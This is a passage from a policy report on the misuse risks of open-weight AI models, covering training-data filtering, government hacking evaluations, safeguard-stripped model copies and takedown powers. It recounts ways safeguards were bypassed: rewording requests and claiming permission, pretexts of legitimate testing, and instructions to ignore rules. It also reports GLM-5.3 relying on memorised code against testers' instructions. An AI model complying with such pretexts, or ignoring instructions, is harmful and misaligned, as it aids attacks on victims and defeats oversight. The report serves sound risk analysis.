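Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found filtering less effective in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). To learn how dangerous the company's open-weight model gpt-oss could become if misused, they acted as attackers before its release and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They gave it a web browser and tasks related to creating threats for biology, and security exercises for hacking. Casper and colleagues report that the form of filtering Wallace's team examined was ineffective on gpt-oss.

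Several things could explain the difference. The larger version of gpt-oss has about 17 times as many weights as the models O'Brien's team trained, and a larger model may learn more from the documents a filter misses. Missing knowledge also matters less when a model can use a browser. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of how data is filtered matter a lot, but developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering, so nobody can make a precise comparison.

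Other research teams have also used filtering to reduce what models know about biological risks, which supports O'Brien's result. But O'Brien's result comes from small research models, and the failure occurred in a commercial model that millions of people downloaded. Until someone repeats the success with a model of that size and publishes the details, it would be unwise to rely on filtering alone when deciding whether to release one.

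Mistakes in filtering are also expensive, because a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed too much, and might then have to start again. The developer has to catch dangerous material in dozens of languages. Filters can also remove too much, as the one in *Deep Ignorance* did when it removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. No one knows how far a model can work out dangerous information by combining harmless documents.

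Filtering training data also can't help with models that already exist. Anyone who doesn't like a filtered model can keep using an older one trained on unfiltered data, or use a new one from a developer that doesn't filter.

### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering creates more durable safeguards when it removes an entire scientific or engineering field. It is less effective against simple tendencies, such as being offensive or agreeing to harmful requests, probably because a model can learn those from a handful of examples. It has also failed with very narrow scientific topics.

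Dangerous biology suits this method fairly well. Everyday tasks such as writing emails or repairing a website rarely require advanced virology, so a developer can remove a lot of it without most customers noticing. Much of it also appears in technical papers with a distinctive vocabulary that a filter can recognise. But the filtered model would lack the knowledge a vaccine researcher needs most, so the researcher might have to use a hosted model whose provider vets its customers.

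Hacking is much harder to separate from useful work. To repair a flaw in a program, someone has to find it and understand what an attacker could do with it, and a working exploit is often the best proof that the flaw is real. A model can learn both attack and defence from ordinary code, manuals and bug reports. Removing all of this from the training data would produce a model that programs poorly, and Bengio and colleagues note that strong coding ability is highly valuable for legitimate uses. Few companies would give that up voluntarily. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without damaging defensive work.

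Anthropic has the same difficulty with its classifiers, but it can loosen them for a trusted customer or tighten them later. A developer that filters training data has to make one decision for all users before anyone has used the model, and that decision stays in effect for as long as copies exist.

A model can also get better at hacking through practice, even if nobody gives it the missing documents. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so the model can learn from exercises by trial and error, as gpt-oss did in OpenAI's tests. Answers in biology take longer and cost more to check, because the real test happens in a laboratory.

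The safeguard most likely to stay in the weights protects against the making of biological weapons, the harm Amodei worries about most. It offers much less protection against the computer break-ins that GLM-5.3 could help with, where the main defense is still to fix the software before someone attacks it.

### Testing a model without its safeguards

Developers should test a model with its safeguards removed before releasing it, because some operators will run it that way. Few developers report doing so. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published results from hostile fine-tuning done before release.

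Even after Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to do harm, it performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both biology and hacking. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open-weight models of the time. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The argument for the release was that the model was too weak to add much danger, which holds even if every safeguard fails. That argument gets harder to make as open-weight models become more capable, and it would not have held for GLM-5.3, which was too good at hacking.

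Such a test can also underestimate what attackers will be able to do. Compressing a model or merging it with another can also weaken its safeguards, and a defence that holds against fine-tuning may fail against one of these. Developers can't test every combination. Casper and colleagues add that a little fine-tuning, or more time to reason, can raise a model's abilities well above what its developer advertised. People will keep finding better ways to use the same weights for years after release, but the developer has to decide whether to release them with only the testing methods available at the time.

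## What open-weight models can do and what they have been used for

Once an operator has removed a model's safeguards, the main limit on misuse is what the model can do. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and this matters more the more capable the model is. In hacking, which governments have tested closely, the best open-weight models can do roughly what the best hosted models could do about half a year earlier. The evidence about what people have done with open-weight models is much patchier.

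### How far behind they are

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023, and hosted models have always performed better than open-weight ones. AISI's first estimate of the gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), matches each open-weight model with earlier hosted models that performed about as well, then counts the months between their releases. The two open-weight models it tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, mostly trailed by four to seven months. For models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

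Some of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally require a specialist with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best hosted models from four months earlier. But eight tasks are a small sample for comparing models at the expert level.

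The institute also runs longer tests on simulated networks, including The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking.

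AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because a step is too hard or because it can't sustain a long plan. The difference matters for misuse because a criminal watching the model could help with the second problem by restating the plan.

Real attacks would often be harder than these simulations, which have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. But the institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warns against applying the results to other fields, such as biology.

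Open-weight models can partly make up for lower skill with lower prices. A full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so 71 attempts with V4-Pro cost about as much as one with Claude. The extra attempts are a big advantage in a simulation, where failure has no consequences, but on a real network the first few failures might alert somebody.

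Open-weight models trail the leading hosted models in hacking ability by four to seven months. If governments shut down every leading hosted model, attackers would lose roughly the last half-year of progress but could still use open-weight models with earlier capabilities. AISI sees the lag mainly as time for defenders to prepare.

### The assessments of GLM and Kimi models

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 after downloading the weights and running the model on its own cloud servers. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026), CAISI rated the model equal to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking ability and to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability.

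CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on wording. It gave the model 30 requests with an openly criminal purpose, and the model refused most of them even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. When CAISI asked it to build exploits in ten tasks that didn't mention a criminal purpose, it never refused. An attacker could therefore get help with exploits without altering the weights. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

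Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July. The British and American institutes tested it together and published their results a week later, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives credit for each stage of an attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, running any code the attacker chooses, which the strongest models reached for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

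K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate reliably how often it would succeed over hundreds, but the one success shows that it can complete the attack. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once somebody gives it a way in. Many small companies, schools and clinics probably have networks like that.

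GLM-5.3 was a larger advance. In September, CAISI ranked it first among open-weight models for hacking, and in Anthropic's tests it nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at attacking browsers. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October and found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

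The security company Irregular found a similar jump. It tests models on 13 simulated attacks, based on real incidents, in which each stage depends on the one before. GLM-5.2 often completed the first stage or two but never a whole attack, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. GLM-5.3 completed three of the attacks at least once and refused none, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Pogorelec (2026) describes the tests in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading hosted models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

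Irregular also found that memorisation may inflate some scores. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts it examined, the model's memory of the original code had helped. A model that remembers the original can look for what has changed, which doesn't work on a company's private software. Irregular had seen hosted models do this too, so the problem may not affect the gap much. GLM-5.3 also kept reproducing memorised code after testers told it not to, which should concern anyone planning to run it as an agent on their own computer.

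### What replaced Fable in June

These measurements help show what the June suspension of Anthropic's models achieved. Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on Friday 12 June. Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on Saturday and released the weights on Tuesday 16 June. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* calls a weekend release unusual and suggests that Z.ai wanted to take advantage of resentment towards Anthropic, which had begun before the suspension. According to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026), Z.ai didn't name Anthropic in its announcement, but complained about access to leading models suddenly ending for non-technical reasons and promised "radical openness".

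A customer who lost Fable on Friday evening could therefore subscribe to GLM-5.2 the next day and download it four days after the suspension. GLM-5.2 scored well below Claude Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI keeps private so that no developer can train on it. Other assessments were more favourable. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that its abilities as an agent rivalled those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were among the best models still on sale, at about half the running cost. Its developer, Z.ai, put its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

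How good a substitute it was depended on the task, as CAISI's scores show:

| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Solving hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

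The joint assessment of Kimi K3 gives GLM-5.2 a slightly higher score for building exploits. The table doesn't include Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but Mythos Preview, announced in April, is an earlier model in the same line. GLM-5.2 replaced only part of what the government had halted. Someone who had used Fable to answer science questions probably lost little by switching to it, but someone who wanted exploits got a model that scored less than half as well as Mythos Preview.

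The table also shows that GLM-5.2 wasn't the best replacement available. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed online throughout the suspension, and both scored higher on the hacking tests. But CAISI had switched off their outer filters to measure what they could do, and the public versions have those filters on. A legitimate security tester might well have chosen Opus 4.8, while a criminal had more reason to choose a weaker model that nobody could filter or take away.

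Criminals have had to replace halted tools before, and the record suggests that switching takes some work. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes an international police operation that has been taking down malicious software services since 2024. One of them, Bumblebee, was back within five months, and another within three. Rhadamanthys, a program for stealing passwords, gained customers when police disrupted its competitors, until police disrupted it too in November 2025. Its users then had to spend time and effort finding another program and rebuilding their attacks around it.

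Changing AI models is often easier than this. Agent software such as OpenClaw already works with many models, so an attacker may only have to change a setting and check that the new model can do the job. Police were able to disrupt Bumblebee a second time because it needed servers to reach its victims. An attacker who runs a model locally doesn't need an outside server to keep the model working, although the attack itself may need one.

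### The two-week delay

Z.ai was more cautious with its next model. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August, it said it would withhold the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released all 320 billion weights under the permissive MIT licence.

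The two-week delay was a brief form of staged release. Two weeks is long enough to test how easily someone can remove a model's refusals, since a hostile fine-tuning run can take minutes. Z.ai may have done such tests, but Anthropic's study showed about a month later that the model's safeguards did not hold.

A delay also gives defenders time to look for flaws. Z.ai reported that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in Linux and in widely used VMware and Apache software. It also offered to scan open-source projects' code for their maintainers. A maintainer who learned of a flaw on the first day could probably have written a fix before the weights came out, but getting the fix installed usually takes much longer. WannaCry's victims had not installed Microsoft's patch almost two months after its release.

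The two-week delay looks even shorter beside the head start that hosted models provide. It adds about a tenth to a lag of four to seven months. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview gave its partners a head start of nearly five months. Anthropic and OpenAI also require organisations to register before using their best hacking models, with no end date for that requirement.

The main value of delaying a release is that the developer can still reconsider it. Z.ai could have extended its two-week delay or cancelled the release if the tests had gone badly. But it had announced the length of the delay in advance, and a company will find it awkward to withdraw a release date it has promised to eager customers. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people used or modified the model after release.

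### Images of abuse

The best-documented misuse of open weights involves images. Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights came out in August 2022, runs on an ordinary gaming computer. Offenders soon began using it and its modified versions to make sexual images of children. They also fine-tuned models on photographs of real victims to produce new images of those victims.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it taken down, studied one dark-web forum in the autumn of 2023. Users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in a month. The charity's analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law. They warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then make as many images as they liked offline, with no chance of detection.

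Video came later. The foundation found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. These figures include only videos its analysts found, so they miss any that offenders made and kept to themselves. They also include videos made with any AI model, so they can't show how much of the increase came from open-weight models.

A Wisconsin case shows how police can still find an offender who uses a local model. In May 2024, federal prosecutors charged a man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. The model's developer had no way to see what he was doing at home, but prosecutors said investigators found him after Instagram reported that he had sent such images to a teenage boy.

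Sexualised deepfakes of adults have followed a similar course. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making images of particular people, most of them on the model-sharing site Civitai. They were generally small add-ons to open-weight image models. 96% of them depicted women, and people had downloaded them nearly 15 million times. Someone could make an add-on in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 photographs. The labels on many add-ons made it fairly clear that they were meant for sexual images, though a download doesn't prove that anyone made one.

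The largest burst of such images came from a hosted model. In late December 2025, users of X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. Users didn't need a powerful computer or any technical skill, and Grok posted the results on X, which has hundreds of millions of users.

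xAI, which owns Grok, could have stopped this on the first day, but it chose to leave a dangerous feature available to a huge audience for more than a week. It limited image generation on X to paying customers on 9 January and announced blocks on undressing real people a few days later, after governments in several countries had protested. Central control did eventually allow xAI to curb the abuse, which no one can do for all the copies of Stable Diffusion.

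### Cybercrime

There are fewer records of open-weight models being used in cybercrime, and they are easier to misread. WormGPT, a service that criminals could pay to write scam emails, appeared in 2023, and its seller said it used the open-weight model GPT-J. By 2025 other sellers were using the same name for services built on different models. Researchers at Cato Networks found that one ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model, while another passed requests to Grok with instructions to ignore its rules.

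A clearer case is LAMEHUG, malicious software that Ukraine's computer emergency response team described in July 2025 and linked with moderate confidence to Russian military intelligence. The program used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5-Coder to write the commands it would run on infected machines. It reached a copy of the model through Hugging Face's service, so the attackers relied on a host that could block them. They apparently decided that this was easier than running the model themselves.

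In August 2025 the security company ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, and researchers at New York University then explained that it was their own experiment. The program used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a local machine to write its attack code. It showed what someone could do with an open-weight model, but it was not a case of criminal use.

Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That description alone doesn't show that the attackers used open-weight models, because open-source agent programs such as OpenClaw can use hosted models.

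The same caution applies to two serious attacks from October 2026. Both involved AI, but that alone doesn't make them evidence against open weights. In one, ransomware criminals used AI to plan and carry out break-ins, with a person approving the steps, and targeted an estimated 62 organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026). In the other, an attacker with suspected links to China used AI to help exploit a flaw in web servers, took full control of 25 of them and got into a network linked to the US government (The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026)).

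### What hosting companies catch

Many of the most detailed accounts of AI-assisted hacking concern hosted models, partly because the providers can see what happened. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to work out how much ransom to demand. In November 2025 it described a campaign that it attributed to the Chinese state. The attackers had told Claude they were doing legitimate security testing, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the work against about 30 targets. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days tracing and banning the accounts and warning the victims, but the attackers had already broken into a few of the targets.

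If the attackers had run the same campaign on a self-hosted model, investigators would have had no provider's logs to read and no accounts to ban. Anthropic's intervention may not have ended the attackers' work, though, because they could open new accounts or switch to another model. A group working for a government can surely afford to run a large model itself.

Providers also miss a lot of misuse. Uren describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He was not an expert, and he often gave Claude vague instructions and let it find the weak points, write the exploits and collect the data. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Claude flagged nine. Each time, he got the model to comply by rewording the request more mildly and insisting that he had permission. Researchers at OALABS learned the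 details from a copy of his files that he had left on a hacked server.

Uren thinks the same man could now do this with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own computer. He may be right, but the tests show only that larger open-weight models have caught up with Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2, for example, roughly equalled it on the simulated networks. These larger models need much more powerful hardware than most people have at home. A smaller model might leave the man more to work out himself.

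His larger argument is that a provider can't judge a hacking request without knowing who is asking and why, so a plausible lie will get past even strict filters. He concludes that governments should work on securing computers rather than on keeping dangerous models from criminals, which he thinks can't be done. The Ethiopian case is good evidence for the first claim but weaker evidence for the second, because the providers had ten flagged requests to investigate, some of them presumably about breaking into companies. They would have had none if the model had been running locally.

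The number of known misuse cases is a poor way to compare the risks of hosted and self-hosted models. Providers publish reports about the misuse they catch, but nobody can write such reports about self-hosted copies, so hosted models look worse.

### Little evidence of harm

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made the best-known case that people had exaggerated the danger of GLM-5.3. On 6 October 2026 he argued that the case for banning open models was weaker because the model had been public for over a month and nobody had traced a serious attack to it (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). GLM-5.3 had reached the level of capability that alarmed people in Mythos Preview in April. Lambert concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model. He expected that such a release would have led to more break-ins,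 but as an acceleration of existing trends.

Lambert was answering strong predictions. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had warned that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. He regards claims like these as falsifiable, and he thought the evidence was going against them.

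What people called Black October followed, with a rush of critical flaws in widely used software and reports of major hacks. By 30 October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his argument but admitted to being "nervous about it". He expected an expensive and turbulent period for software companies, and no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for it. He also thought there was little separating a situation where technology companies have to work extra hard from one where public infrastructure fails.

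The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Lambert uses this example to explain why an exploit is not yet a disaster. The result is alarming, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the site, find something valuable in their files and make money from it. Good tests of exploit-building are therefore weak evidence of how much crime will follow.

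Private use leaves few traces. Victims can see that someone has broken in, but they usually can't tell which model wrote the exploit. Suppose investigators have a 2% chance of identifying the model in any attack that uses a self-hosted copy of GLM-5.3. After 50 such attacks, there would still be a 36% chance that nobody had traced any of them to the model. A month is also a short time to discover a break-in, investigate it and publish the results.

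This reply has limits. With 200 attacks and the same rate of identification, the chance of no traced case falls below 2%, so a long silence would eventually be informative even if detection were poor. And if attackers were shutting down power grids and hospitals every week, the public would notice long before anyone identified the software, whichever model was responsible. Lambert's evidence counts heavily against the prediction that an open-weight Mythos would quickly cripple society, but much less against the prediction that it would help criminals rob more companies, because the increase could look much like an ordinary bad year.

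Black October doesn't show how much harm came from open weights either. Defenders use the same models to look for flaws, so a surge in disclosures may mean that they are repairing old software faster. Attackers can also use each disclosure to find the flaw in systems that haven't installed the fix. Measuring the harm from open weights would require knowing which model the attackers used and whether they could have done the same with a hosted one.

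Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) tried to make the disagreement easier to settle by publishing nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack with AI might happen. The predictions, in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, cover cyber, biological and chemical attacks. For everyday cybercrime, the best evidence will probably keep coming from seized computers and from attackers who, like the man in Addis Ababa, leave their files exposed.

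## What hosting platforms, cloud providers and regulators can still switch off

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer shut the model down itself, but most operators still depend on other companies. They need somewhere to download the weights and a powerful enough computer to run them, and many rent the computer or pay someone else to run the model. Governments can pressure all these companies, and any operator they can find. These measures can stop many people, but they can't recall copies already downloaded and often don't stop people who have prepared for them.

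### Model-sharing platforms

*Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads up to August 2025, describes Hugging Face as the main global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. Removing a model from it makes the model much harder to find. But there are other platforms, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and a Chinese company has little reason to follow an American takedown.

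Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but enforcement has been patchy. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the platform hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which are labels for models whose safeguards have been removed. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking, but left up another version without safeguards from the same uploader. Users must accept conditions before downloading that version, which the uploader says refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. A third version, from someone else, also stayed up, although its page describes it as built for offensive cybersecurity and its makers say they have tested it producing working ransomware.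 Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one version and left the others.

The figure of 6,500 is only a rough guide to the problem. It depends on labels that uploaders choose, so it misses unlabelled modified models, and it may count the same model several times in different compressed sizes. Many of these models are probably too small or too old to help much with a break-in. Hugging Face could use the labels to find thousands of modified models with a simple search, but it chooses to leave them up.

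The wording of the policy partly explains that choice. It forbids models designed for attacks, and someone who removes a model's refusals hasn't necessarily designed it for that purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the safeguard-removal tool Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that the process simply turns a model into "an answering machine". He says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). In the same report, Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. If Hugging Face removed the October model because its name stated a forbidden purpose, the uploader could avoid the rule by choosing a blander name.

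Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, makes the best case for stricter enforcement. He accepts that determined criminals can strip out safeguards themselves, but considers that different from handing unrestricted models to everyone. Removing the modified versions would therefore do some good even if the originals stayed up.

A takedown can also move the files to another host. In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai announced, under pressure from payment processors, that it would ban models designed to imitate real people. It gave uploaders a short time before removing the models, during which users organised an archive and put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, 404 Media found. The payment companies had power over Civitai because it needed to take customers' money, but they had none over volunteers copying files for free. When Transformer's *Why is Hugging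 Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* identified models that broke Hugging Face's rules, here too the company removed only some of them.

Platforms could get better at finding modified copies of a model. A file's fingerprint no longer matches after any change to the weights, but researchers are developing ways to infer which original a modified model came from, and to put marks in the weights that are meant to survive modification. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that people can defeat both methods with some effort. It also says that the original's restrictions on use often get lost when people upload modified models.

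Some developers are preparing in case Hugging Face stops hosting some models. Noema Atlas is an open-source network that sends weights directly between users' machines. AI-Radar links it to fears, heightened by the shutdown of Claude Fable 5, that a government might restrict access to Chinese weights. Casual users will probably stay with Hugging Face because it is convenient. But if platforms remove models that many lawful users want, they may push those users to a network where nobody can remove anything.

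### How much memory a model needs

Once an operator has the file, whether they still need anyone's help depends mainly on memory. A computer normally has to hold all the weights in memory while the model runs:

memory for the weights = number of weights × bytes per weight

Developers often publish weights at two bytes each, and operators can compress them to one byte or half a byte.

| Model | Two bytes per weight | One byte | Half a byte |
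|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, 8 billion weights | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| GLM-5.3, 320 billion weights | 640 GB | 320 GB | 160 GB |
| Very large model, 1 trillion weights | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

A laptop with 16 GB of memory can run the small model at half a byte per weight and have plenty left for other programs. It couldn't run the same model at two bytes per weight, because the weights alone would fill the memory, and the model needs more for the text it is processing.

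At two bytes per weight, GLM-5.3 would fill eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre processors, which have 80 GB each, again with no room for text. Very few people have such a machine at home, so almost anyone who wants to run the uncompressed model has to go through a company that can refuse them. Compressed to half a byte per weight, the model takes up 160 GB and fits on two of Nvidia's small Spark computers, which have 128 GB each and went on sale in 2025 at about $4,000 apiece. The compressed model would be slow and probably somewhat less capable, but someone planning a single burglary could wait for its answers.

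The trillion-weight model would almost fill four Sparks even at half a byte per weight. Companies that rent out computers have more power over models of this size, and over anyone who wants to run many copies at once. A criminal with two Sparks can run one slow agent, or perhaps a few, but running hundreds of agents against hundreds of targets takes a data centre, whose owner could shut them down.

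Open-weight models differ too much in size for a single rule to make much sense. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most-downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, and a cloud company can do nothing about the small ones.

### Companies that run open models for customers

People without the hardware to run an open-weight model can send their requests to a host, a company that runs such models for its customers. Hugging Face advertises more than 45,000 models through these companies. A host that runs GLM-5.3 has much the same power over its customers as Anthropic has over people who use Claude, but only on its own servers. If 20 companies host a model and 19 drop it, their customers can move to the twentieth.

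The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that checking customers and monitoring use now fall mainly to platforms and downstream companies, because users no longer have to go through the developer to reach the model. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, so it has an interest in leaving this work to others. But it's hard to see who else could do it after a release.

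A host could ask customers to prove who they are and explain what they are doing, then check whether their requests fit the explanation. To limit the burden, it could reserve these checks for the most capable models or the heaviest users. Some criminals would get through with stolen documents or a plausible lie. The man in Addis Ababa who used hosted models to break into at least 14 companies mostly insisted that he had permission.

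Checks would catch some capable attackers as well as careless ones. The makers of LAMEHUG, probably Russian military intelligence, relied on a hosted copy of Qwen. The House Homeland Security Committee's report on Chinese open-weight models (2026) describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly carried out with an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker was paying a host for access to the model, the host could have cut it off, but nobody could have done so if the model was running on the attacker's own machine.

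There seems to be no reliable public figure for how much open-weight use passes through hosts. Download counts don't measure it, because a host can download a model once and serve it to a million people. Payments to developers don't measure it either. Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had never paid a Chinese developer for the Chinese models they use, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb's assistant for guests and property hosts, which runs on customised Qwen models, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day but might account for only a few downloads.

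Because the largest models need so much memory, most lawful use of them probably goes through hosts or rented machines, since few businesses want to buy and maintain that much hardware. Airbnb, for instance, runs its Qwen models on an American service provider's computers. Criminal use may be quite different, because criminals, unlike most businesses, have a reason to avoid hosts.

### Clouds and chips

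Cloud companies also rent out computers on which customers can install whatever they like. The company knows who is paying and how much computing power they use, but it normally doesn't read their requests to a model. If a victim traces an attack to a rented machine, the company can shut the machine down within minutes, but the customer may have another copy of the weights at home and an account elsewhere.

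In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who train very large models. Identity checks would help investigators find a customer later. The reports would be less useful against someone running a finished model, which takes far less computing power than training one. If each processor costs $3 an hour, renting eight for an afternoon to run GLM-5.3 would cost around $100, and the order wouldn't look unusual.

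Governments can also restrict AI chips. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China argued that the United States and its allies still control the key chokepoints, because China can't make leading AI chips at the scale it needs and depends on foreign cloud computing. The committee also found gaps in the rules and their enforcement. *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* (Pearson, 2026) reports the committee's statement that restricted chips reach China through sophisticated smuggling networks. Chip controls can slow the training of the next model and limit how many copies of the current one can run at once, but they don't switch off chips that somebody has already bought.

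Chips could in principle have such a switch, but Nvidia publicly rejected the idea in August 2025, arguing that hackers could exploit it. Others have proposed hardware that would run an encrypted model only after an authorised party unlocked it, but nobody has demonstrated this on the largest models. Such hardware wouldn't help with GLM-5.3, because that model's unencrypted weights are already public.

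Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face gives the main supplier of AI chips control of the main library of open-weight models. A government that wants a model taken down may find this convenient, since Nvidia needs its permission to export chips and has a lot to lose. People who chose open weights so that no central party could switch off their models will probably be unhappy with it.

### The EU's recall power

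Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the most explicit power to recall a model. The Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can open a discussion with the provider, which may offer to fix the problem in another way. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, but not from this power.

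The Commission's power under Article 93 applies to the provider, which limits its effect on copies that people have already downloaded. The Act defines recall for AI systems but not for models, so it is somewhat unclear what Article 93 requires for published weights. The Commission could certainly expect the developer to take down its own download page, ask platforms to remove other copies and warn the business customers it knows about. It could not expect the developer to delete files from strangers' computers, and Article 93 doesn't require those strangers to delete them.

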